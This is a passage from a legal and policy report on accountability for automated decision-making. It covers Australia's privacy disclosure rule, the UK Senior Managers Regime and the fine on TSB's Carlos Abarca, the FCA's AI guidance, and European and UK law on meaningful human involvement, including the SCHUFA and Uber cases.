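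The guidelines illustrate this with several decisions in which a person has, or could have, the last word.

| Decision | What the person does | Why the program's part may be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | A loan officer decides | The officer almost always follows the risk score |
| Suspension of an online seller | Staff can reverse it | They rarely do, because they consider the program highly accurate |
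| Scholarship | A panel decides and can ignore the ranking | The panel takes the ranking into account |
| Insurance claim | A claims officer receives a rejection from the program | The program does not explain it |
| Rental application | An employee assesses it | The score appears on the assessment screen |

The scholarship panel may be doing its job well. The loan and insurance examples are more troubling, because heavy reliance and missing reasons are also signs of nominal accountability. But the OAIC uses these signs only to decide whether an organisation has something to disclose, so once the bank has updated its privacy policy, its loan officers can keep following the score as before.

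The guidelines are not binding, and a court might read "substantially" more narrowly. An organisation that relied on a narrower reading would risk breaching the disclosure rule to avoid adding a few sentences to its website.

### A rental application that nobody opened

Suppose the nurse who could not get a loan applies to rent a flat. The property manager, a company with turnover of $8 million, receives 40 applications. Its software scores each one on income, employment and rental history, then ranks them. A leasing agent reads the top five and picks a tenant. The nurse ranks 23rd because her pay is uneven, so the agent never opens her file.

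The company arranged for the software to rank applicants, the software used their personal information, and the result affected their access to housing. The ranking was a key factor because it determined whose files the agent read. The rule therefore applies, even though a person chose the tenant and could have opened any of the 40 files.

Under APP 1.8, the company must describe the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. The company would probably describe choosing a tenant as a decision to which the software contributes. That is accurate for the five applicants whose files the agent read, but the software came close to deciding alone on the other 35.

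The company might write: "We use software to score rental applications on income, employment and rental history. Our staff consider the scores when choosing tenants." The OAIC might expect more, because it wants policies to be meaningful to a reasonable person and to help people contest decisions. But the company does not have to publish trade secrets. The nurse would not learn from these sentences that her shifts lowered her score or that nobody read her application.

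The rule requires disclosure only in an organisation's published privacy policy, which an affected person may never see. LSJ reports that in June 2026 two committees of the Law Society of New South Wales suggested that organisations alert affected people in good time and tell them whether they can have the decision reviewed.

If the software only checked that forms were complete and the agent read all 40, the company would probably have nothing to disclose. But the company would be unwise to claim that an experienced agent considers every application if the agent reads only five. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims, including claims about algorithms. HSF Kramer recounts that in 2022 a court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay $44.7 million because it had promised to find the cheapest rates while its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more.

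### What an inadequate policy could cost

The consultant Neely (2026) writes in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that an organisation whose privacy policy lacks required content can face an infringement notice and penalties of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or been harmed. HSF Kramer puts the maximum penalty for a serious or repeated interference with privacy at $50 million or more. The first civil penalty under the Privacy Act was imposed on Australian Clinical Labs in October 2025, for $5.8 million.

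On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its newer powers. According to *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026), the notices followed a sweep of 60 organisations that began in January and included the rental sector. A common fault was a poor explanation of how businesses collect information in person. The rule on automated decisions had not yet started, so the notices could not have enforced it, but they suggest that the OAIC is prepared to penalise a deficient policy.

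The property manager can avoid that penalty by adding the right paragraph. It does not have to make its agent read more files.

### What the rule does not provide

A contact for people who want to see or correct their information is the closest the policy comes to naming anyone. The OAIC expects a job title, phone number and addresses, but it accepts a generic email address, and the person who answers it need not have any connection with the decision.

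The nurse also gets no general right to have a person reconsider her application, whereas European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. The rule sets no standard for how much time, information or authority the agent must have. The OAIC's factors include how likely staff are to override a program, but an organisation does not have to make overriding easier.

According to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), the OAIC answers that disclosure helps people use rights they have elsewhere, such as under discrimination law or an industry code. This could help someone who suspects that software marked them down because of a disability. It is less useful to the nurse, because discrimination law protects attributes such as age, race and sex, but not shift work.

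A second round of privacy reform might help the nurse more. HSF Kramer reports that the government has indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about how an organisation makes significant automated decisions, and for compulsory privacy impact assessments of high-risk activities. Neither is in force. With the right to information, she might learn that the software penalised uneven pay and send the agent a year of payslips, but the agent would not have to look at them.

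### Directors' duty of care

Section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 requires directors and other officers in every industry to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. They owe this duty to the company, so the nurse could not sue them for breaching it, but ASIC can take them to court. Directors should take seriously the risk that a tool will expose the company to lawsuits or scandal.

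On 5 March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court delivered his judgment in *ASIC v Bekier*. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first Australian case to consider directors' use of AI in the boardroom. AI was a side issue in the case, in which ASIC had sued directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over the company's dealings with its bank and with junket operators, who bring in high-spending gamblers.

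The subject arose because Star's directors received enormous bundles of papers before meetings. Lee compared the modern board pack to "an electronic publishing project", according to AICD's *AI and board reporting*. Capital Brief's *Former Star CEO Matthias Bekier, general counsel Paula Martin breached Corporations Act* reports that, while reading out his judgment, he warned that an unwieldy pack is no defence and that directors should not outsource their analysis of it to AI. He accepted that directors may use AI to find their way through the papers if they do so in a controlled and transparent way and don't come to rely on it, according to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*.

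The result may matter more for AI systems than these remarks. Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, and he later disqualified and penalised both. ASIC's case against the non-executive directors failed. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that these directors were entitled to rely on the two executives to raise serious risks, which neither did.

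Suppose the property manager's operations chief learns that the software ranks nearly all shift workers last, and that this could seriously damage the company. If she keeps this from the board, she probably faces more legal risk than directors who had no reason to suspect a problem. This gives senior executives a strong motive to report problems but gives directors less reason to look for them. Lee did, however, criticise Star's board for not pressing management harder.

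In a lecture in late May, Chief Justice Andrew Bell of New South Wales similarly said that directors cannot hand their responsibilities to AI software, because the Corporations Act contemplates delegation only to other "persons". According to Gilbert + Tobin, he suggested that boards ask managers whether they used AI to prepare board papers and how they checked the output. He also cautioned directors against refusing AI that could improve their decisions.

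A lecture does not bind any court, and both judges were mainly concerned with AI that directors use in their own work. Neither set a standard for how closely a board must watch the software its company uses to choose tenants.

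## The UK Senior Managers Regime and AI

No regulator has yet published a decision on reasonable steps under Australia's Financial Accountability Regime. The United Kingdom has had a similar regime since 2016, and in 2023 a regulator there fined a bank's former chief information officer for trusting a technology supplier too readily. The case did not involve AI, but it is probably the best guide to how a regulator would treat an executive who buys an AI tool and takes the supplier's word that it works.

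Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### Functions, statements and conduct rules

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime first applied to banks and later to insurers and almost every other firm the FCA authorises. It covers independent online lenders, which the Australian regime would not.

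A senior management function is a top role that the regulators define in their rules, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. A firm ordinarily needs a regulator's approval before someone takes on one of these roles, whereas the Australian regulators only register people. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out the parts of the business they answer for.

None of the senior management functions is specific to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators see no need for one and are likely to focus on the chief operations function, whose holder usually runs the firm's technology. In 2023 the Bank of England issued principles for banks on managing model risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

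The conduct rules are the enforceable standards of behaviour. A senior manager must:

- take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control;
- take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulatory requirements;
- delegate only to suitable people, and oversee what those people do;
- tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know.

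A more basic set of conduct rules applies to nearly everyone at a bank except staff in support jobs such as catering. These rules require due skill, care and diligence, so the case reviewer in the loan example would have a personal duty in the UK but not under the Australian regime. It would be harsh to enforce that duty against someone with so little time and no power to reverse a refusal. It would be better to use the rule on delegation against the executive who set up the job that way.

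The certification part of the regime covers people below the top level who could do significant harm. Their firm must check every year that they are fit for the job. The people covered include staff who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether those algorithms comply with the rules, so the UK already ties named people to particular trading algorithms, but it does not do this for models that decide who gets a loan.

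### Who has to prove what

Senior managers also have a statutory duty of responsibility. A regulator can take action against a senior manager if it shows that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

A 2013 Act would have required senior managers whose area broke the rules to satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected strongly, and in 2016 Parliament put the burden of proof on the regulator instead.

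This matters for AI because an opaque model makes fault harder to prove. Under the 2013 version, an executive who could not explain why a tool refused nurses would have faced a serious risk of sanction. Now the regulator has to work out what the executive should have done differently. The executive still has good reason to keep records, since the regulator can draw adverse conclusions if there are none.

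The regulators can fine a senior manager directly, with no upper limit, and can ban them from the industry. Accountable persons in Australia face no such fine for breaching their own duties.

### What Carlos Abarca relied on

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After a successful takeover bid by the Spanish bank Sabadell in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform. Two Sabadell companies, together known as SABIS, would build and operate it. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. He had previously been chief executive of the Spanish half of SABIS.

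TSB's arrangements were thorough on paper. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) against Abarca describes several layers of committees, a separate risk team, internal auditors and consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. The risk register listed Abarca as the owner of the risk that migration would cause instability. Executives completed a grid of assurance questions, stored their evidence in a virtual data room and signed statements that their departments were ready.

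TSB also had clear warnings. It had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each ran into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of these incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. That month, the chief risk officer reported to the board that TSB still could not understand its exposure to SABIS's services. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contract with any of them. Even so, TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

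Abarca's assurance came together in the last three weeks.

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that three had confirmed and that some tests were unfinished |
| 10 April | The fourth confirmed, on the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
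| 17 April | SABIS completed the outstanding tests, and Abarca signed his statement for the board |
| 18 April | The board received a 972-page memo recommending migration |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrated |

In the letter of 5 April, SABIS wrote of the unfinished tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations contained caveats about outstanding work. SABIS did not pass those confirmations to TSB at the time, so Abarca relied on SABIS's description of them. He did not ask for an update once the tests were complete. His statement dealt with SABIS in a single paragraph, which ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers.

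The data moved successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. In practice, TSB could not go back to the Lloyds systems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

### Why the PRA fined him

According to the Bank of England's announcement, Abarca did not ensure that TSB adequately reassessed the supplier as the work went on, or that it obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He also gave too little thought to whether he should investigate further before reassuring the board. The PRA found that he had broken the conduct rule on taking reasonable steps to ensure compliance, in this case with the PRA's outsourcing rules.

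The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. He settled early and paid £81,620. TSB had already agreed to pay the PRA £18.9 million.

The PRA needed to show only that Abarca held the responsibility and had checked too little. Unlike the investigators into Robodebt, it did not need to establish what he had known, and it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

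Abarca also had real power over the work he was accountable for. He had played a key part in postponing the migration in 2017, so he evidently had the influence to slow it down again. He chaired the committee that oversaw the work and could have asked SABIS for the test results. The PRA's fine would be much harder to justify if he had asked for the evidence and been powerless when the supplier refused.

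Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA found that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, which implies that executives in that position could have responded in different ways and still complied.

### The same letter from an AI supplier

Suppose a British bank is about to introduce the loan tool. On 1 June the supplier writes that it will finish testing the tool on people with irregular incomes within two weeks and expects no problems. The bank's chief operations officer tells the board that the supplier has confirmed the tool is ready, and the bank starts using it on 20 June.

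On the PRA's reasoning, the officer has treated a forecast as a fact. A reasonable step would have been to get the test results on 15 June, read the exceptions and tell the board about any that mattered. If the tool had already refused a surprising number of nurses in a pilot, the officer should also have asked whether the supplier's earlier assurances were reliable.

An AI supplier may have built its tool on another company's model and a third company's data, and either could change without the bank knowing. The PRA held that Abarca needed to know whether SABIS was actually testing, monitoring and controlling its subcontractors, and that relying on contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules was not enough. A bank buying an AI tool could ask who approves updates to the underlying model, and for the results of the last test after an update.

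The analogy is limited because TSB and SABIS belonged to the same group, so Abarca was well placed to demand evidence. A large AI company may refuse to show a mid-sized bank how its model works, or may not fully know. The bank could still test the tool from outside, such as by running 2,000 old applications through it and checking whether it refuses people who went on to repay their loans. If the supplier will not allow even that, the reasonable step may be not to buy the tool. The Abarca case does not settle how much of this a regulator would require.

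Mistaken refusals also would not threaten the bank's soundness as a prolonged outage might, so the PRA might have little interest in them. The FCA might have more, because its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That duty doesn't oblige a bank to lend to anyone, but an executive who ignored evidence that a tool was turning away good applicants could have trouble defending that choice.

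### What the Treasury Committee wanted

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, thought that executives needed clearer instructions. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, recommended that the FCA issue practical guidance by the end of the year explaining how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who is accountable when AI causes harm, and what level of assurance senior managers need.

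The deciding issue in Abarca's case was the "level of assurance". FCA officials had already told MPs, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that senior people at firms would answer for harm caused through AI. That left open how a senior manager can tell beforehand whether they have checked enough, which the committee's recommendation addresses.

The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the charge in April, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. As Regulation Tomorrow reports, the FCA pointed to a 2024 publication that explains how its framework, including the Senior Managers Regime, applies to firms' use of AI. This is a fair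 response to the claim that AI is unregulated, but a weaker one to the committee's question about what the existing rules require in practice.

### The five human roles in the Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official who was about to leave, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions. It classifies uses of AI by what they leave for the person to do, and rates how well the Senior Managers Regime works for each. The loan examples below are hypothetical.

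| Human role | Loan example | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: uses AI as a tool | An officer asks for a summary of the nurse's payslips | Effectively |
| Collaborator: plans and acts with AI | The officer and the AI work out together what she can afford | Effectively |
| Consultant: decides after AI recommends | The AI recommends refusing her, and the officer decides | Effectively, though the officer may need to challenge the AI |
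| Approver: authorises what AI has prepared | The AI prepares a refusal, and a reviewer signs it off | With more difficulty, because oversight is harder |
| Observer: monitors while AI acts within limits | The AI refuses her, and a manager watches the overall results | Under strain, because control is hard to demonstrate |

People are still fairly closely involved in most uses of AI in retail finance. But Mills cites an industry survey in which more than half of the firms were piloting or using AI agents. He expects many firms to move well along the spectrum of autonomy by 2030, but doubts that much of the industry will become fully autonomous.

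The strain he describes arises because a model can be opaque, its performance can drift as conditions change, and companies outside the firm may own parts of it. A senior manager would still be formally responsible for the result, but it would be difficult to show that they had exercised any control over it or, if they had not, to work out what they should have done.

The spectrum is useful for comparing systems, but it describes the role a firm intends someone to have. In the loan example, the bank's organisation chart shows the case reviewer as an approver, but the reviewer cannot reverse a refusal and does not receive the data that an observer would need. The regime could also become difficult to apply earlier than the table suggests, because a loan officer who accepts every recommendation is nominally a consultant even though the AI is making the decisions.

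Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. He reasons that adding AI to an already automatic process, such as screening loan applications, does not change the human role. That is true of the staff's tasks, but if the bank replaces a simple formula with a model that nobody there can explain, its executive loses some ability to oversee the tool.

### What Mills thinks a reviewer needs

Mills is blunter about human review than either Australian financial regulator. He calls it "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Firms need to do more than assert that a person is "in the loop". They need to decide what that person is supposed to do, what they will see, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and where they can escalate it.

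The bank in the loan example would do badly on nearly all of these, because even escalating a file to the credit risk team does not help the applicant.

Recording challenges could help even at this bank. Suppose the reviewer objects to 50 refusals in a month and the credit risk team rejects every objection. If 40 of the 50 applicants were shift workers, the records would give the executive in charge good evidence of a fault in the tool. Without them, each objection would be lost once its file was closed. The records would also make it much easier for a regulator to show that an executive who saw the pattern and did nothing had failed to take reasonable steps.

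Mills does not suggest how many files a reviewer can handle or how often a firm should test its reviewers. He leaves firms to decide based on how risky an action is and whether they can undo it. His approach is sensible for a review of a whole industry, but it means a bank could answer all his questions in a policy document and still give its reviewers too little time.

### Where he would take the regime

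Mills did not recommend replacing the regime or creating a senior manager role for AI. No firm that took part in the review argued for a different model of accountability. The firms wanted a clearer explanation of what counts as reasonable steps, and some thought this would make them more confident about using autonomous systems.

He recommended that the FCA monitor how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, and explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps in those conditions. Firms should test systems both before launch and while they are running, and have controls that detect unexpected behaviour. If supervision then shows that the current rules are not working, the FCA should consider changing them. The FCA's board and executives make the decisions.

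He also argues for keeping individuals personally accountable, because a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but an executive whose own income and career are at risk has a reason to resist. This depends on executives expecting enforcement, but the PRA took almost five years after TSB's failed migration to fine Abarca.

### The FCA's examples and their critics

On 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the Treasury Committee's deadline, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. Its examples come from supervision, discussions with industry and the AI Lab, a programme that lets firms test AI systems with the regulator's support. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the aim as helping firms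 apply the existing framework.

One of the FCA's warnings, reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026), bears directly on oversight by senior managers, because the PRA had criticised Abarca in nearly the same words for being "over-reliant" on SABIS's confirmation. The two regulators apparently agree that executives can't rely on a supplier to check its own system.

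David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was disappointed by the FCA's findings. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026), he argues that they shed little light on what the regulator expects. The warning about suppliers is one example. Every bank that buys a model relies on its supplier to some extent, but one bank might read the supplier's audit report once a year, while another might rerun old applications after every update. An executive who could be fined personally would reasonably want to know whether the first bank has done enough.

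The FCA added a page on AI agents on 24 November. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers the FCA's expectations of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A provider that the FCA does not authorise has no senior managers under the regime, so nobody there would be personally liable under it as Abarca was.

The Treasury can bring the most important suppliers under direct supervision as "critical third parties". The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions that year. This could give regulators information that a single bank could not get on its own. But Mills stresses that such supervision adds to a firm's own responsibilities and does not replace them.

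### The case for a general standard

The regulator has good reasons not to write a detailed rule. Such a rule might soon be obsolete, since more than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on his review. A small credit broker and a national bank also need different checks. A general standard can cover both, as well as faults that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the standard.

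The TSB case offers another reason. The bank's executives filled in a detailed checklist with 20 categories of evidence, but nobody read a supplier's letter sceptically and asked what had actually been finished. A long official list of AI checks might easily produce more documents like TSB's 972-page memo without that scrutiny.

A general standard works less well when few decisions show what it means. If an AI system failed today and regulators took as long to decide the case as the PRA took to decide Abarca's, executives would not know how the standard applied to it until late 2031.

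More detailed examples would address much of Rundle's criticism without setting a threshold. The notice on Abarca is useful because it includes dates, quotations and the questions he did not ask. An equally specific, anonymised account of an AI purchase could describe what the supplier promised, how many cases the bank tested, what the executive saw and what happened next. Other firms could then judge how their situation differed.

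### Trimming the regime

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators also consulted on changes intended eventually to halve the regime's burden on firms, with the first new rules planned for mid-2026. Firms would get more time to seek approval for someone filling an unexpected vacancy, and could report changes to statements of responsibilities in batches. Later legislation would let the regulators approve fewer roles in advance and would move the certification requirements from statute into the regulators' own rules.

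The proposals keep the duty of responsibility and its test of reasonable steps. Batching is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble if responsibility for an AI tool moves from one manager to another. Suppose the chief operations officer passes the loan tool to the chief risk officer in January and the bank reports this in June. If the tool fails in March, the regulator's copy of the statement of responsibilities will still name the chief operations officer. The PRA used Abarca's statement to establish what he was responsible for, including how he and another senior manager had divided the work on outsourcing.

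Approving fewer roles in advance could matter more. Before approving a new chief operations officer, a regulator can ask how the candidate would check an AI supplier's claims. If the role no longer needed approval, only the bank could ask. Moving certification into the regulators' rules could have the opposite effect, because regulators could then act without waiting for Parliament to extend the category that covers trading algorithms to people who approve credit models. That would add to the burden on firms, which the reforms are meant to reduce.

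## Meaningful human involvement in European and UK data protection law

The Senior Managers Regime is mainly aimed at executives, such as the one who answers for the loan tool. European data protection law is more useful for examining the role of the person who handles the nurse's file. An important decision may be unlawful if that person's involvement was only a formality, although the law does not require the organisation to name them.

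Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". It applies only if the decision has legal effects for someone or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation can make such a decision only if:

- it is necessary for a contract with the person;
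- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organisation needs neither an exception nor these safeguards. This gives it a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, and it costs least if that employee only clicks a button. Regulators and courts therefore have to look at what the employee does. They test for meaningful human involvement, which requires that a human took a real part in the decision and did not merely pass on the machine's output.

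### A credit score that was already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

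This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender had made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but if it had not made a decision, the rules on automated decisions did not require it to explain the calculation to her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. It also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

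Under Australia's new privacy rule, a bank whose loan officers almost always follow a risk score only has to disclose such decisions in its privacy policy. In the EU, whoever produced the score would need one of the three exceptions.

In this ruling, the CJEU took the German court's finding about banks as given and did not examine how their staff reviewed applications. It therefore did not decide how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive.

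### What Uber could show about its reviewers

Drivers in a case against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, wanted to know how the companies' algorithms had managed, fined and dismissed them. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the fraud cases before it deactivated drivers' accounts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this review was meaningful, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

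The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court reports (one of its barristers advised the drivers' lawyer). The decisions were therefore solely automated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Uber ruling, the evidence included no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently.

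Uber's description of its risk team's job was not enough. Evidence that the team had spoken to, say, 300 drivers and reinstated 80 of them would have made its case much stronger. An organisation that says a human reviewed a decision should be able to produce that sort of evidence fairly easily.

The court also refused to let the companies use trade secrecy to withhold their explanations altogether. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, records that three of the four drivers in the deactivation case succeeded and that the fourth had not shown enough to succeed. According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola case had asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated rides.

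Uber did not immediately give the drivers the explanations they had won on appeal. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, as the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR.

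The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber €825m over automated suspensions* reports that Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 there was no final judgment.

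By Uber's own account, a computer could suspend a driver before anyone had looked at the case. If a person reviewed the case three days later and lifted the suspension, the driver would still have lost three days' income from the app. The Dutch authority treated the temporary suspension as a significant decision in its own right, so a careful review before permanent deactivation would not have made the suspension lawful.

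A foundation has since brought a collective claim over how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out the foundation's argument that software does both without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. No court has ruled on the claim yet.

The article may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes this change. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The EU AI Act's separate requirements for human oversight would not depend on the outcome.

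### What the UK changed in February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

| Article | What it does |
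|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" |
| 22B | Restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health data |
| 22C | Requires safeguards for the person affected |
| 22D | Lets ministers define meaningful involvement and add to the safeguards |

Under UK law, an organisation can now usually automate a significant decision without one of the three European exceptions if it uses no sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

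This weakens the incentive to add a token reviewer. In the EU, involving a human can prevent a decision from being prohibited, whereas in the UK it mostly spares the organisation from having to provide the safeguards. The incentive to avoid a prohibition remains in the UK where a decision uses sensitive data. For example, if the loan tool inferred from the nurse's payslips that she had been ill, the bank might need her explicit consent to automate the refusal.

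Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's finances or reliability, as in a credit score. Under Article 22D, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, declare that a particular kind of involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to require that reviewers be able to reverse a decision, or to accept a much weaker check.

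The same Act sets a weaker check for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an official has that opportunity, even if the official never uses it.

### The ICO's five factors

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement requires a human who:

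- reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- is able to influence that outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These are close to the authority, competence and information that make up most of oversight capacity. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention how long the reviewer has for each case. The law firm Slaughter and May sees more emphasis on the reviewer's own capacity than in earlier guidance.

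The factors apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If a bank rechecks 50 of its 1,000 weekly refusals, the other 950 have had no human involvement. A person must also review each decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should keep a record of what that person did.

Designing the system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because the designer finished work long before the applicant applied. Entering the data does not count either. Australia's aged care assessors do little more than enter data when they record an older person's answers and an algorithm sets the funding level, so they would probably fail the ICO's test.

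In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as one that automatically rejects a type of payment card in a shop, does not make a decision. Software makes a decision when it analyses someone's rental history and behaviour to determine whether they can rent an expensive property. A fixed formula with many weighted answers, like the one for aged care, could be harder to classify, though the ICO treats an automated assessment of someone's entitlement to benefits as a decision.

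A decision is clearly solely automated when an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift according to predicted productivity and nobody reviews the amount. The same is true when a bank uses a customer's profile to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit and a human reviews the decision only if the customer objects.

The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less helpful. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not say whether the manager asked why the employee was late or had ever declined to issue a warning. A firm could copy this arrangement and still have a manager who issues a warning whenever the system flags someone.

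The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final version was due in the summer, but none appears to have been published by early December. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance stays available until the final version is published, and the new guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Firms can use the draft to see how the regulator interprets the Act, but some details could still change.

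### What employers called decision support

On the same day, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of automated recruitment for which it talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding was that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, although most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions.

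The tools scored CVs, written answers, video interviews and psychometric games. Employers generally told hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and choose who went through to the next stage. They argued that this was meaningful involvement, but could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though the manager made them and had the training and access needed to review those candidates properly.

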